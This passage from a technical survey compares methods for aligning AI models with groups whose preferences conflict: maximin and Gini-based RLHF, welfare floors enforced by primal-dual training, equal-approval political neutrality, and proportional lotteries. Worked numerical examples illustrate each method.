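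The resulting policy's shortfall in Nash welfare is at most the same error multiplied by a factor that measures coverage. The factor is large if some party's comparisons include few responses like those the best policy would give, so collecting more comparisons of other responses doesn't help much. The guarantees also assume that people answer sincerely and that the developer considers only policies that always give the same response to a given prompt. The second assumption excludes compromises in which the model varies its response.

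### Training on the worst group's loss

A developer can also skip the reward models. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO). They calculate the usual loss $L_g(\pi)$ on the comparisons of each group $g$ and solve

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(\pi).$$

During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and increases the weights of groups with high losses, so those groups have more influence on the next updates. Each comparison must be labelled with the group it comes from. The researchers prove that the procedure converges for a simple class of policies. They also fine-tuned language models on opinion data from different countries and report smaller differences between groups and better results for the worst-performing ones.

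The method does not need scores to have a fixed zero point, because its loss depends only on differences in score. But the loss measures how well the policy's implied scores predict a group's choices, so the method protects people from poor prediction of their choices rather than from low utility. A group whose choices the policy predicts badly need not be the group that is worst off.

Suppose a model starts with equal chances of producing A and B, and let $t$ be the implied lead of A's score over B's. Raising $t$ lowers M's loss and raises N's, and the two losses are equal at $t = 0$. The larger loss is smallest at that point, so training leaves the model unchanged, with each member of M getting 8.5 on average and each member of N getting 3. N does better than under ordinary pooled training, which would have moved the model towards A. But maximin over utilities would have chosen B every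 time, giving each member of N 5. Group-robust training can't produce that result, because the point where the two losses are equal doesn't depend on the strength of the groups' preferences or their level of utility.

Careless annotators cause more trouble with this method than in ordinary training. If one group answers at random, its loss on each comparison can't fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only when the two responses' scores are equal. Minimising the worst-off group's loss would then keep the policy at its starting point, even if everyone else agreed on an improvement. The method is better suited to groups that have clear preferences but differ in how much data they supply or which prompts they care about. In those cases, giving a neglected group more weight can improve the model for that group without overriding the others' preferences.

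### Generalised Gini training

Maximin gives weight only to the worst-off group, while a generalised Gini welfare function gives some weight to everyone and more to those who are worse off. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023) apply such a function in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* to systems with several objectives, such as the interests of different users. They use comparisons of the system's behaviour to learn a reward with one component for each objective. They assume that people prefer the behaviour with the higher Gini welfare, rather than the higher total reward as in standard methods, and then train the policy to maximise that welfare. They tested the method in three simulated environments.

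Annotators in this method judge which outcome is better overall, including how evenly it treats the objectives, whereas annotators in MaxMin-RLHF report which outcome suits them. This method's reward therefore includes its annotators' views about fairness.

Siddique and colleagues, in the 2026 work that uses the same function, apply it after training. They take a policy that maximises total reward and leave its parameters alone. A second, smaller network learns to estimate how much each possible action would add to Gini welfare in the long run. When the system acts, it uses the probabilities

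$$\pi'(a\mid s,R) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,R,a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $a$ is an action, $s$ is the current situation, $R$ lists the rewards that each objective has received so far, and $Q$ is the second network's estimate. The formula has the same form as the solution to the RLHF objective, with estimated welfare in place of the reward.

The network needs $R$ because the fairest action depends on what has already happened. Suppose two users have received 10 and 2 points, and the system can give one more point to either of them. If the lower total has weight $w_1$ and the higher has a smaller weight $w_2$, helping the second user gives a welfare of $3w_1 + 10w_2$. Helping the first gives $2w_1 + 11w_2$, which is lower. If the totals were reversed, the system should help the first user. An assistant that treats every prompt in isolation can't distinguish these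 cases, so a developer who wants to be fair over a person's whole use of the assistant has to keep a record of how well it has served each user.

The theory leaves open whether a fair chance is enough or the result itself must be fair, a question that also divided Harsanyi's critics. Siddique and colleagues say they want to maximise the welfare of people's expected totals, which requires only a fair chance. Their main theorem, however, concerns the expected welfare of the totals people actually end up with, which requires a fair result. Suppose a coin flip decides between policy A and its mirror image A′, and welfare gives a weight of ¾ to the worse-off group and ¼ to the better-off group. Each group expects 5.5, so the welfare of expected totals is 5.5. But whichever way the coin lands, one group gets 1 and the other 10, so the expected welfare is only 3.25.

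The researchers tested the method on simulated control problems with known rewards, not on language models or human comparisons. In a model of sea otters and the abalone they eat, it produced more balanced populations than either ordinary training or training directly on Gini welfare. It did less well on a task in which an agent harvests four crops. The table shows the results for one of the three learning algorithms they tried.

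| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on total reward | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same policy, adjusted after training | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |

Adjusting the policy after training raised the total but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. Training on Gini welfare did much better for that crop but lost about 31% of the total reward. With the other two algorithms, even Gini training left the worst-off crop close to zero. A later adjustment might fail because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, so an action that the original policy almost never takes needs an enormous estimated benefit before it becomes common. The same problem would arise with a language model that has almost stopped producing the answers a minority wants.

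### Comparing the methods

| Method | Group information needed | Rule optimised | Data cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator identifiers and the number of groups | Maximin over groups | Enough comparisons from each group to fit its own reward model | GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, with simulated annotators |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Group labels, or groups found by sorting annotators | Maximin over groups | Less from each group if their tastes overlap | Three models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, with simulated groups |
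| Multi-party RLHF | Party labels | Sum, Nash welfare or maximin, with equal weight for each party | Low for each party if many parties share a few features | Proofs that assume linear rewards |
| Group-robust preference optimisation | Group labels | Smallest possible loss for the worst-predicted group | Enough comparisons to estimate each group's loss, but no reward models | A convergence proof and language models trained on opinion data |
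| Gini training from preferences | A reward component for each objective | Generalised Gini | Comparisons that reflect how fair an outcome is overall | Three simulated environments |
| Gini adjustment after training | A running record of each objective's rewards | Generalised Gini | Records of the original policy's behaviour, but no new human comparisons | Simulated control problems |

A developer who has no group labels but knows which answers came from the same annotator could use the sorting step of MaxMin-RLHF, put the resulting reward models on a common scale, and then apply any of the rules to them, not just maximin.

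The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF used models of at most seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model could find a compromise more easily, for example by recognising from a prompt whether the user wants a brief answer. It could not remove a conflict between groups that send identical prompts and want different responses. Tests with real annotators would need to measure how much of the disagreement comes from such conflicts, since only these force the developer to choose which group gains.

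## Floors and limits on harm as explicit constraints

A developer who objects to how policy A treats group N can keep average utility as the objective and add a separate requirement that N's utility stay above some level, called a welfare floor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) describes training that maximises one population's expected reward, minus the usual drift penalty, subject to a minimum expected reward for a protected group. To use this method, a developer needs preference data from an identified group and a reason for choosing that minimum.

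Suppose the floor for N is 4. Policy A gives N a 1 and fails. B, C and D all meet the floor, and B has the highest average of the three, 6.4.

B gives each member of N a 5, which is above the floor of 4. If the assistant can vary its behaviour, the developer can give up this surplus to raise the average by having the assistant sometimes choose A. When the assistant chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, N expects $5 - 4p$, which equals 4 at $p = 0.25$. At that probability, M expects 7.75 and the average is 6.625.

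### A binding floor adds weight

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method for constrained problems moves the floor into the objective. With a multiplier $\eta \ge 0$, define

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\eta) = 0.7\,u_M + 0.3\,u_N + \eta\,(u_N - 4).$$

Suppose the developer chooses the policy to maximise $\mathcal{L}$, and an opponent then chooses $\eta$ to minimise it. If N has less than 4, the bracket is negative and the opponent can push $\mathcal{L}$ down without limit by raising $\eta$, so the developer has to meet the floor. If N has more than 4, the opponent's best choice is $\eta = 0$, which leaves only the average. When the developer can mix policies, the order of moves makes no difference, and there is a value of $\eta$ at which the solution to the constrained problem also maximises $\mathcal{L}$.

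Collecting the terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\eta) = 0.7\,u_M + (0.3+\eta)\,u_N - 4\eta.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the floor's only effect is to add $\eta$ to N's weight. The best mixture can include both A and B only if they score equally, which requires $7 + (0.3+\eta) = 4.9 + 5(0.3+\eta)$, or $\eta = 0.225$. N's total weight is then 0.525, so each of its 30 members counts 1.75 times as much as a member of M. This is the same ratio at which B overtakes A in a weighted sum.

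The multiplier is also the rate at which the average falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 4 to 4.1 would lower the average by 0.1 × 0.225, or about 0.02 points. A floor that the best policy would meet anyway has a multiplier of zero.

| Floor for N | Best single policy | Best mixture | Average under the mixture | Extra weight on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 7.3 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 75% A, 25% B | 7.075 | 0.225 |
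| 4 | B | 25% A, 75% B | 6.625 | 0.225 |
| 5.25 | C | 50% B, 50% C | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| 6 | None | None | – | – |

As the floor rises, each additional point for N lowers the average by at least as much as the one before. The average falls by 0.225 points for each point N gains when the floor is below 5, and by 1.8 points for each point N gains when it is between 5 and 5.5.

The right weight can't replace the floor, though. At $\eta = 0.225$, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, so a developer who trained with that weight alone could end up with A.

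The mixture meets the floor only on average, because N still gets a 1 whenever the assistant uses A. As with the coin flip between A and A′, this matters less if the assistant draws again on every prompt than if the developer draws once before training. A floor on every response would exclude A, so the developer would have to return to B. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns against limits on a language model's individual responses, because training becomes brittle when it has to control the worst case over all possible responses.

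### The impact of a model

A real assistant can behave in far more than four ways, and each person's welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the problem becomes linear if people's utilities are linear. As in the linear models described earlier, a response has features $\phi(x,y)$, and a person $n$ with weights $\theta_n$ gets a utility of $\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_n$ from it. In deployment, the model repeatedly chooses between two responses. Write $\alpha_z$ for the difference between their features in choice $z$. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, so person $n$'s expected gain over a coin flip is

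$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\big].$$

The person's weights $\theta_n$ don't depend on the choice $z$, so they can move outside the average:

$$U_n(\theta) = \theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\big].$$

The vector $\psi$, the model's impact, measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. The model affects people's welfare only through $\psi$.

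Suppose an assistant faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the responses differ by 4 units of detail, and in the other by 4 units of politeness. If the model picks the more detailed response with probability $p$ and the politer one with probability $q$, its impact is $(2p-1,\; 2q-1)$. The possible impacts fill a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. With more kinds of choice and more features, the shape has more sides, but it is always convex and symmetric around zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of parameters produces each impact inside the shape, leaving aside parameters that never affect a choice. A developer can therefore choose an impact inside the shape and then find the model that produces it. A model can only approach impacts on the boundary, because always picking the politer response would require an infinitely large weight on politeness.

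Suppose M's weights on detail and politeness are (3, 1) and N's are (−2, 1). Always choosing the more detailed and the politer response gives the highest average gain. Each member of M then gains 4 points over a coin flip, and each member of N loses 1. If the developer requires that N do no worse than a coin flip, the best model still always picks the politer response but picks the more detailed one only 75% of the time. M's gain falls to 2.5, N's rises to 0, and the average falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

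With a floor $b_n$ for every person, the general problem is

$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n\cdot\psi \ge b_n \text{ for every } n.$$

If any impact meets all the floors, the solution also maximises $\sum_n (w_n+\eta_n)\,\theta_n\cdot\psi$, where $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone whose floor doesn't bind. In the example, N's extra weight $\eta_N$ is 0.75. A developer can protect groups the same way by using each group's average weights and setting one floor per group.

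### Where to set the floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. Some need no common unit of utility, because rescaling a person's utilities scales both sides of the constraint by the same factor. The objective still needs a common unit, since it adds up people's gains.

| Floor for each person | Guarantee | Needs a common unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nobody does worse than with a model that chooses at random | No |
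| Minus a share $\epsilon$ of the person's best possible gain | Nobody falls further below the random model than that share | No |
| Their gain under a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences | Nobody would rather have the random dictatorship | No |
| The maximin value | Everyone gets at least the highest level that all can reach together | Yes |

The last floor breaks ties that plain maximin leaves unresolved. If two policies make the worst-off equally well off but one is better for everyone else, maximising the average above the floor selects that one.

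A related constraint lets people accept a loss if others gain enough. Each person has a degree of public spirit $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a new policy is acceptable to them if

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{their loss} \;\le\; \gamma\times\text{the gain in average utility}.$$

In the running example, moving from C to B takes 0.5 points from each member of N and raises the average by 0.9, so they would accept the move if $\gamma$ is at least 0.36. Moving from C to A takes 4.5 points from each of them and raises the average by 1.8, so $\gamma$ must be at least 0.71. With $\gamma = 0$, nobody may lose anything compared with the starting policy.

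Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit in the other direction, which caps how far the average welfare of everyone except person $n$ may fall below a reference level. This stops a developer from sacrificing too much of other people's welfare to accommodate person $n$.

### Floors tested on real preferences

The researchers applied the framework to four sets of human choices. In the smallest, 19 people connected with a food charity each made 45 choices about which organisations should get donated food. The others covered kidney allocation, the Moral Machine's trolley problems (who should die in an unavoidable car crash), and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries made more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses. For Community Alignment, the researchers converted the text of each response into 15 interpretable features and kept the 2,387 annotators who had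 made at least 20 comparisons. The researchers fitted each person's weights to that person's choices.

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed on how much each mattered. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. Floors matter more in the second case because a model that follows the average can go against a person's preferences on most choices.

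On the Community Alignment dataset, every method without a floor (maximising the average, standard RLHF and random dictatorship) left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues then imposed three floors, each tighter than the last, that approached the coin-flip level from below. Nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped further with each tightening. They show this loss in charts without stating its size, so it is unclear from the study whether the loss is small.

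Most of the loss came from a few annotators. When the researchers removed someone whose floor was binding, everyone else became better off. The same thing happened when they set each person's floor below the coin-flip level by 5% of that person's best possible gain.

Individual floors call for caution because measurement error may partly determine whose floors bind. The Community Alignment annotators made an average of 57 comparisons each, which is not many for estimating 15 weights. When the researchers used two random halves of the data to estimate how much each annotator's participation helped or hurt each of the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. An annotator whose weights are badly estimated can look like someone with very unusual tastes, and the floor then makes everyone else worse off to protect preferences that nobody has. Group floors are less affected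 because errors partly cancel in the group's average.

### When utilities are not linear

All these guarantees apply to the fitted utilities. Suppose someone likes medium-length responses and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 0 to short, medium and long ones. A linear model with length as its only feature will give length a weight of zero for this person, because they want more length as often as they want less. Their fitted welfare is zero under every model, so a floor of zero always appears to be met. But a model that always chose a long response over a medium one would leave them half a point worse off than choosing between the two by coin flip would.

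Adding squared length as a second feature fixes this case. If the three lengths are 1, 2 and 3, the person's utility is 4 × length − length² − 3, which is linear in the two features apart from a constant. The rest of the framework applies unchanged, but the developer needs enough data to estimate the extra weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested squared features on their four datasets. Predictions clearly improved only for kidney allocation, where accuracy on held-out choices rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. The model with squared features did worse on the food and Moral Machine data. On Community Alignment, it was more accurate but gave less reliable probabilities. If people's true utilities included the squared terms, a developer who ignored them and maximised the average would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of total welfare.

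Those figures are reassuring about the average, but a small loss in the total could still put particular people well below their guaranteed minimum. On Community Alignment, individuals' welfare under the two models had a correlation of 0.79, so some people's results changed a good deal.

The guarantees also assume that the developer knows which choices the model will face and that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the network that computes the features, so a floor calculated beforehand would hold only approximately.

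### Enforcing a floor during training

For a large language model, developers can't calculate the best impact directly, so they adjust the policy and the multiplier in turn. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe the general procedure:

1. Train the policy for a while on the ordinary reward plus $\eta$ times the protected reward, with the usual drift penalty.
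2. Measure the average protected reward under the new policy.
3. Raise $\eta$ if that reward is below the floor and lower it if it is above, but never below zero. Then return to step 1.

Optimisation researchers call this primal-dual training, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual one. So far, developers have used it mainly for safety, maximising helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness under a limit. To protect N instead, a developer would use N's reward model as the protected reward. The mathematics is the same, but the safety experiments don't show how well the method handles conflicts between groups.

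The procedure may never settle on one policy, as the running example with a floor of 4 shows. Suppose there is no drift penalty, the developer fully retrains the policy each round, and $\eta$ changes by 0.1 for each point above or below the floor. Training starts at $\eta = 0$ and produces A, which leaves N 3 points short, so $\eta$ rises to 0.3. That is above 0.225, so the next policy is B, which exceeds the floor by 1 point, and $\eta$ falls to 0.2. Training then produces A again, and $\eta$ rises to 0.5. From then on, training produces B three times and A once, in a cycle that repeats forever.

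Over many rounds, A comes up in 25% and B in 75%, which is the best mixture. But a developer deploys the model from the last round, which will be either A or B. Averaging the rounds doesn't help in practice, because averaging the parameters of large networks doesn't average their behaviour.

With a drift penalty, the policy changes gradually with $\eta$ instead of jumping. If the starting model is equally likely to use A or B and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model uses A a quarter of the time at $\eta \approx 0.25$. But Li and colleagues point out that ordinary primal-dual training, which takes only a few steps on the policy between changes to $\eta$, doesn't guarantee that the final model is close to the best one. In their version, each round computes a provisional policy and multiplier, uses them to predict the next change, and then corrects the real ones. They prove that the last round converges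 to the optimum if training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with an error that depends on the quality of the reward estimates and the network's flexibility.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids adjusting the multiplier by using a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the limit. In the running example, the objective would be

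$$0.7\,u_M + 0.3\,u_N - \kappa\,\max(4-u_N,\,0).$$

Any $\kappa$ above 0.225 makes the 25–75 mixture the best choice, so the developer doesn't need to know this threshold exactly. A constant extra weight on N has to be set more precisely, because a weight of 0.3 would make the system choose B every time and give N more than the floor requires.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) measured the effect of a wrong multiplier $\lambda$ in language models from the Llama and Qwen families. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and the system picked the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harmfulness. Average harmfulness exceeded the limit when $\lambda$ was too low, while a $\lambda$ that was too high produced responses that met the limit but were less helpful than they could have been.

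### Floors that cannot all be met

A developer can set floors that are each reasonable but impossible to meet together. In the running example, M can have 8 if the assistant uses A at least a third of the time, and N can have 4 if it uses A at most a quarter of the time. No mixture of the four policies meets both floors.

The usual theory assumes that all the constraints can be met at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues require that at least one impact meets every floor. Li and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.

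If the developer runs primal-dual training anyway, both multipliers keep growing because at least one group is always below its floor. Eventually they are so large that the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 no longer matter. With equal step sizes, the multipliers for M and N approach a ratio of 4 to 3, and the rounds average 28% A and 72% B. This mixture minimises the sum of the two groups' squared shortfalls, which gives the groups equal weight even though M has more than twice as many people. The developer set out to maximise average utility but ends up applying a different rule, with no warning except the growing multipliers.

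*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier. This keeps training stable but no longer guarantees the floor, because the cap limits how much average utility the developer will give up to meet it. With a cap of 1, a floor of 5.25 for N would produce B, which gives N only 5, because moving towards C takes an extra weight of 1.8. The language-model experiment with this cap fine-tuned Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, on helpfulness and harmfulness.

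Every floor in the table of suggestions is achievable by construction. Choosing at random on every question gives everyone a gain of zero, so a floor of zero can always be met, but random choice may be the only way to meet it. This happens in the example with detail and politeness if we add one user who cares only about politeness and dislikes it. To keep this user at zero or above, the model can't favour polite responses. Members of N then accept no extra detail, because no extra politeness makes up for it, and members of M accept no less detail. The only model that meets all 101 floors chooses at random on every question.

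The maximin value is also zero here, so a floor set at that value has the same result. Letting each person lose up to 5% of their best possible gain helps little, since M's gain rises only to 0.35 out of a possible 4. With thousands of annotators who disagree about many features, a combination of people like this is quite likely. Floors for groups, or a larger permitted loss, are therefore more practical than a strict guarantee for every individual.

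### Equal approval as a constraint

A developer can also require that groups do equally well. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes such a standard, maximum equal approval, for controversial topics. Under this standard, the assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves.

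A parity constraint between M and N adds a term $\mu(u_N-u_M)$ to the average, where $\mu$ may take whatever value produces equality. This selects C, with a weight of at most 0.25 on M and at least 0.75 on N. If C is unavailable, only D gives the groups the same utility, and D wins only if $\mu$ is at least 1.2, which makes M's weight −0.5 or lower. The developer would then be rewarding the model for making members of M worse off, which is levelling down. A floor can't create such a reward, because its multiplier only adds weight.

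*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by considering only Pareto-efficient responses and choosing the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without C, this selects B. If the efficient responses form a continuous range with some favouring each side, exactly one wins equal approval, and it is also the maximin choice. With only a few responses, the two rules can select different ones. For example, a response with 90% approval from one side and 60% from the other has a higher minimum than one with 50% and 70%, but also a larger gap.

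To test the standard, Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive issues in American politics and adapted ten Reddit posts on each into prompts. They collected eight responses to every prompt. Five were the default answers of different AI models, and GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side's perspective. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one response on each. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for six of the eight types of response.

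| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other response did so on more than 15%. Compared with GPT's default, it raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03. Approval of Grok's default was just as equal between the two sides but lower on both, so equal approval alone is a poor target.

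Participants approved of the balanced response less than one written for their own side. The gap averaged under 10% but was much larger on some issues, including 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who objected to any mention of the other side's case.

On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. A developer could therefore have set a floor of 0.60 for each side and chosen, from the responses that met it, the one with the highest average approval. Unlike parity, this would allow some imbalance where one side could gain a lot and the other would lose little.

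The study shows that evenly approved answers exist on these issues, at least among Americans recruited online. The study didn't include training a model to produce them. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) outlines how a developer might do so, by surveying people about many variants of an answer and then training a model to stay close to the one with the highest equal approval.

Parity also depends on both sides using the rating scale the same way. If conservatives trusted AI less and rated every response 0.1 lower, equal scores would require answers tilted towards conservatives. A floor set at each side's rating of a common baseline answer would cancel that difference.

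Critics also object to treating the sides as equals, because formal equality can preserve the status quo when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the smaller side is often the less powerful one and already gets more influence per person under their rule, and that people often dispute which side has more power. Another problem is that people can approve of something untrue. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly for this reason, and they expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, though they haven't tested this. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable and that developers can only approximate it.

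The rule protects a side with 1% of the population as much as one with 49%, so it matters a great deal which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest counting any position that enough people hold, whatever its merits, with exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

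## Dividing a model's behaviour in proportion to support

Equal approval protects a small group as strongly as a large one, while maximising average utility can leave a small group with almost nothing. Another approach is to tie a group's influence to its size, so that 30% of the people determine about 30% of the model's behaviour. The model then behaves differently on different occasions, instead of always following a compromise or doing whatever is best for the worst-off.

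The simplest proportional method is random dictatorship, in which the assistant picks one person at random and does what that person would like most. In the running example, M's 70 members like A most and N's 30 members like C most, so the assistant uses A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. The expected value is 8.65 for each member of M and 2.35 for each member of N.

If no policy gives anyone a utility below zero, every group's expected utility is at least its population share of the highest utility it could get. For N that is 30% of 5.5, or 1.65. The guarantee doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, because the method uses only people's favourites.

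### A single model that acts like a lottery

A developer could run random dictatorship by training a separate model for each person and drawing one at random for each prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can often have the same expected effect on each person as this lottery. In their framework, a model affects people's welfare only through its impact, and the lottery's impact is the average of the impacts that each person would choose. If that average lies strictly inside the range of achievable impacts, a single model can reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, a single model can only come close.

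In the earlier example with detail and politeness, M wants more detail, N wants less, and everyone wants politeness. Under the lottery, the more detailed response comes up 70% of the time, and a model can match this with a weight of about 0.21 on detail. The politer response comes up every time, and a model can approach this but not match it. A model could match the lottery exactly if even one user preferred rude responses.

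Ordinary RLHF turns out to produce a lottery of this kind in the same framework, even though it pools everyone's comparisons anonymously. Write $\mu_z$ for the share of annotators who pick the first response in choice $z$, and $\alpha_z$, as before, for the difference in features between the two responses. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the fitted parameters $\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)\,\alpha_z\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

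The left-hand side gives the features the model delivers on average. The right-hand side gives the features someone would deliver by drawing an annotator for each query and copying that annotator's choice. The two sides are equal, so each person's expected welfare is the same either way.

The result assumes that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, and that it picks between two responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If, in addition, annotators always pick the response they prefer and each is equally likely to label any query, RLHF has the same expected effect as random dictatorship. An annotator who labels twice as many comparisons has twice the influence. If 30% of the answers are mistakes, the model's random choices reproduce those mistakes too.

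### Why the same method favoured majorities earlier

In the running example, the model produced A every time after standard preference training. That analysis used the same fitted scores, but it assumed that the trained policy always produces the highest-scoring response. The table shows how likely each of the four responses becomes under different assumptions, starting from a model that is equally likely to produce each.

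| How the model responds | A | B | C | D | Expected utility (M, N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from a random pair with the fitted probabilities | 35% | 33% | 27% | 5% | 7.50, 3.68 |
| Produces any response, after training with $\beta = 1$ | 40% | 35% | 22% | 3% | 7.77, 3.48 |
| Produces any response, after training with $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 22% | Under 1% | 0% | 9.33, 1.90 |
| Produces the highest-scoring response | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10, 1 |
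| Follows a random dictator, who may choose any response | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 8.65, 2.35 |

The first row is the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse. Copying a random annotator on each pair would produce the same percentages overall, but not on every pair. The model picks A over B 53% of the time, while 70% of annotators do.

Language models do not normally choose between two finished responses, so the middle rows are closer to practice. Developers typically use weak drift penalties, which largely remove the lottery, so the random-annotator result describes most assistants poorly.

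### When a lottery gives up too much

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier case, 60% of people prefer one response by 3 points and 40% prefer the other by 8. Always giving the second response would make people 0.7 points better off on average than a coin flip. Random dictatorship gives the first response 60% of the time, which leaves people 0.14 points worse off on average than a coin flip.

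Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible average gain, whatever chance each person has of being drawn. The proof relies on populations whose strong preferences almost cancel out, so that even the best model produces only a small average gain. A very small share therefore need not mean a large loss in utility.

They also prove an upper limit on the loss, which is small when people's preferences lie close to the average. In their four datasets of human choices, the lottery lost a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and less where majorities were larger. When the simulated choices were nearly free of error, welfare varied less between people under the lottery than under the other methods.

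### Estimating group sizes without labels

To run random dictatorship, a developer has to know people's favourites, and pooled comparisons don't always reveal them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with two populations:

- In the first, a third of people rank three responses $x, y, z$, a third rank them $y, x, z$ and a third rank them $z, x, y$.
- In the second, two-thirds rank them $x, y, z$ and one-third rank them $z, y, x$.

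In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer $x$ to $y$, $x$ to $z$ and $y$ to $z$. Although these comparisons are identical, random dictatorship would produce $y$ a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore look for a method that works from pooled comparisons and satisfies four axioms. They define a group as all the people who share a favourite response.

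- Monotonicity: if some people move a response up their rankings, the model does not produce it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one response above another, the model produces the first at least as often as the second.
- Population-proportional alignment: the model produces each group's favourite with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the group's population share. The fraction can depend on the population but must be above zero.
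- Population-bounded manipulability: the size of a group limits how often it can get its favourite by misreporting its preferences.

RLHF without a drift penalty satisfies the first two axioms, and Nash learning from human feedback satisfies only Pareto efficiency. Neither is proportional. When people split 51 to 49 between two responses, a shift of two points completely reverses the result.

The new method starts from an upper limit on each group's size. People whose favourite is $y$ vote for $y$ in every comparison, so they can't outnumber the voters for $y$ in its worst result. Write $u_y$ for that lowest share of the vote. The model then produces each response with probability

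$$\pi(y) = \frac{u_y}{\sum_{z} u_z}.$$

In the running example, the worst result is 70% for A, 30% for B and C, and zero for D. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives the share of the time the model produces it, which is 54% for A and 23% each for B and C. B is nobody's favourite, but the limits alone don't rule out that it is N's favourite. Every group is guaranteed at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of its proportional share, and M and N each get exactly that. Each member of M expects 8.27, and each member of N 2.96.

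The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of ten responses. The data then provide no basis for producing one response more often than another, even though half the population might rank a certain response first and the other half rank it last. Producing all ten equally often gives that response a 10% chance instead of 50%. Kim and colleagues show that, for this reason, no method that uses only such data can guarantee every group more than 2/n of its share, where n is the number of responses. With ten responses, that limit is 20%.

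In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some groups nothing. People preferred the method's recommendation to a random film 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for RLHF. An adjustable version of the method can gradually raise the 60% figure towards 78%.

The language-model results are less convincing. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences to name a favourite colour from a list of ten. The worst-represented group got 9% of its share. Choosing uniformly at random would have given every group at least 10% of its share, because each colour would be chosen 10% of the time and no group can exceed 100% of the population. In two further tests with simulated groups split 80–20, the worst-represented group's percentage rose from 38% under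 DPO to 50% when the groups preferred conflicting styles, but only from 13% to 14% when they preferred conflicting levels of expertise.

### Several reward models in place of one

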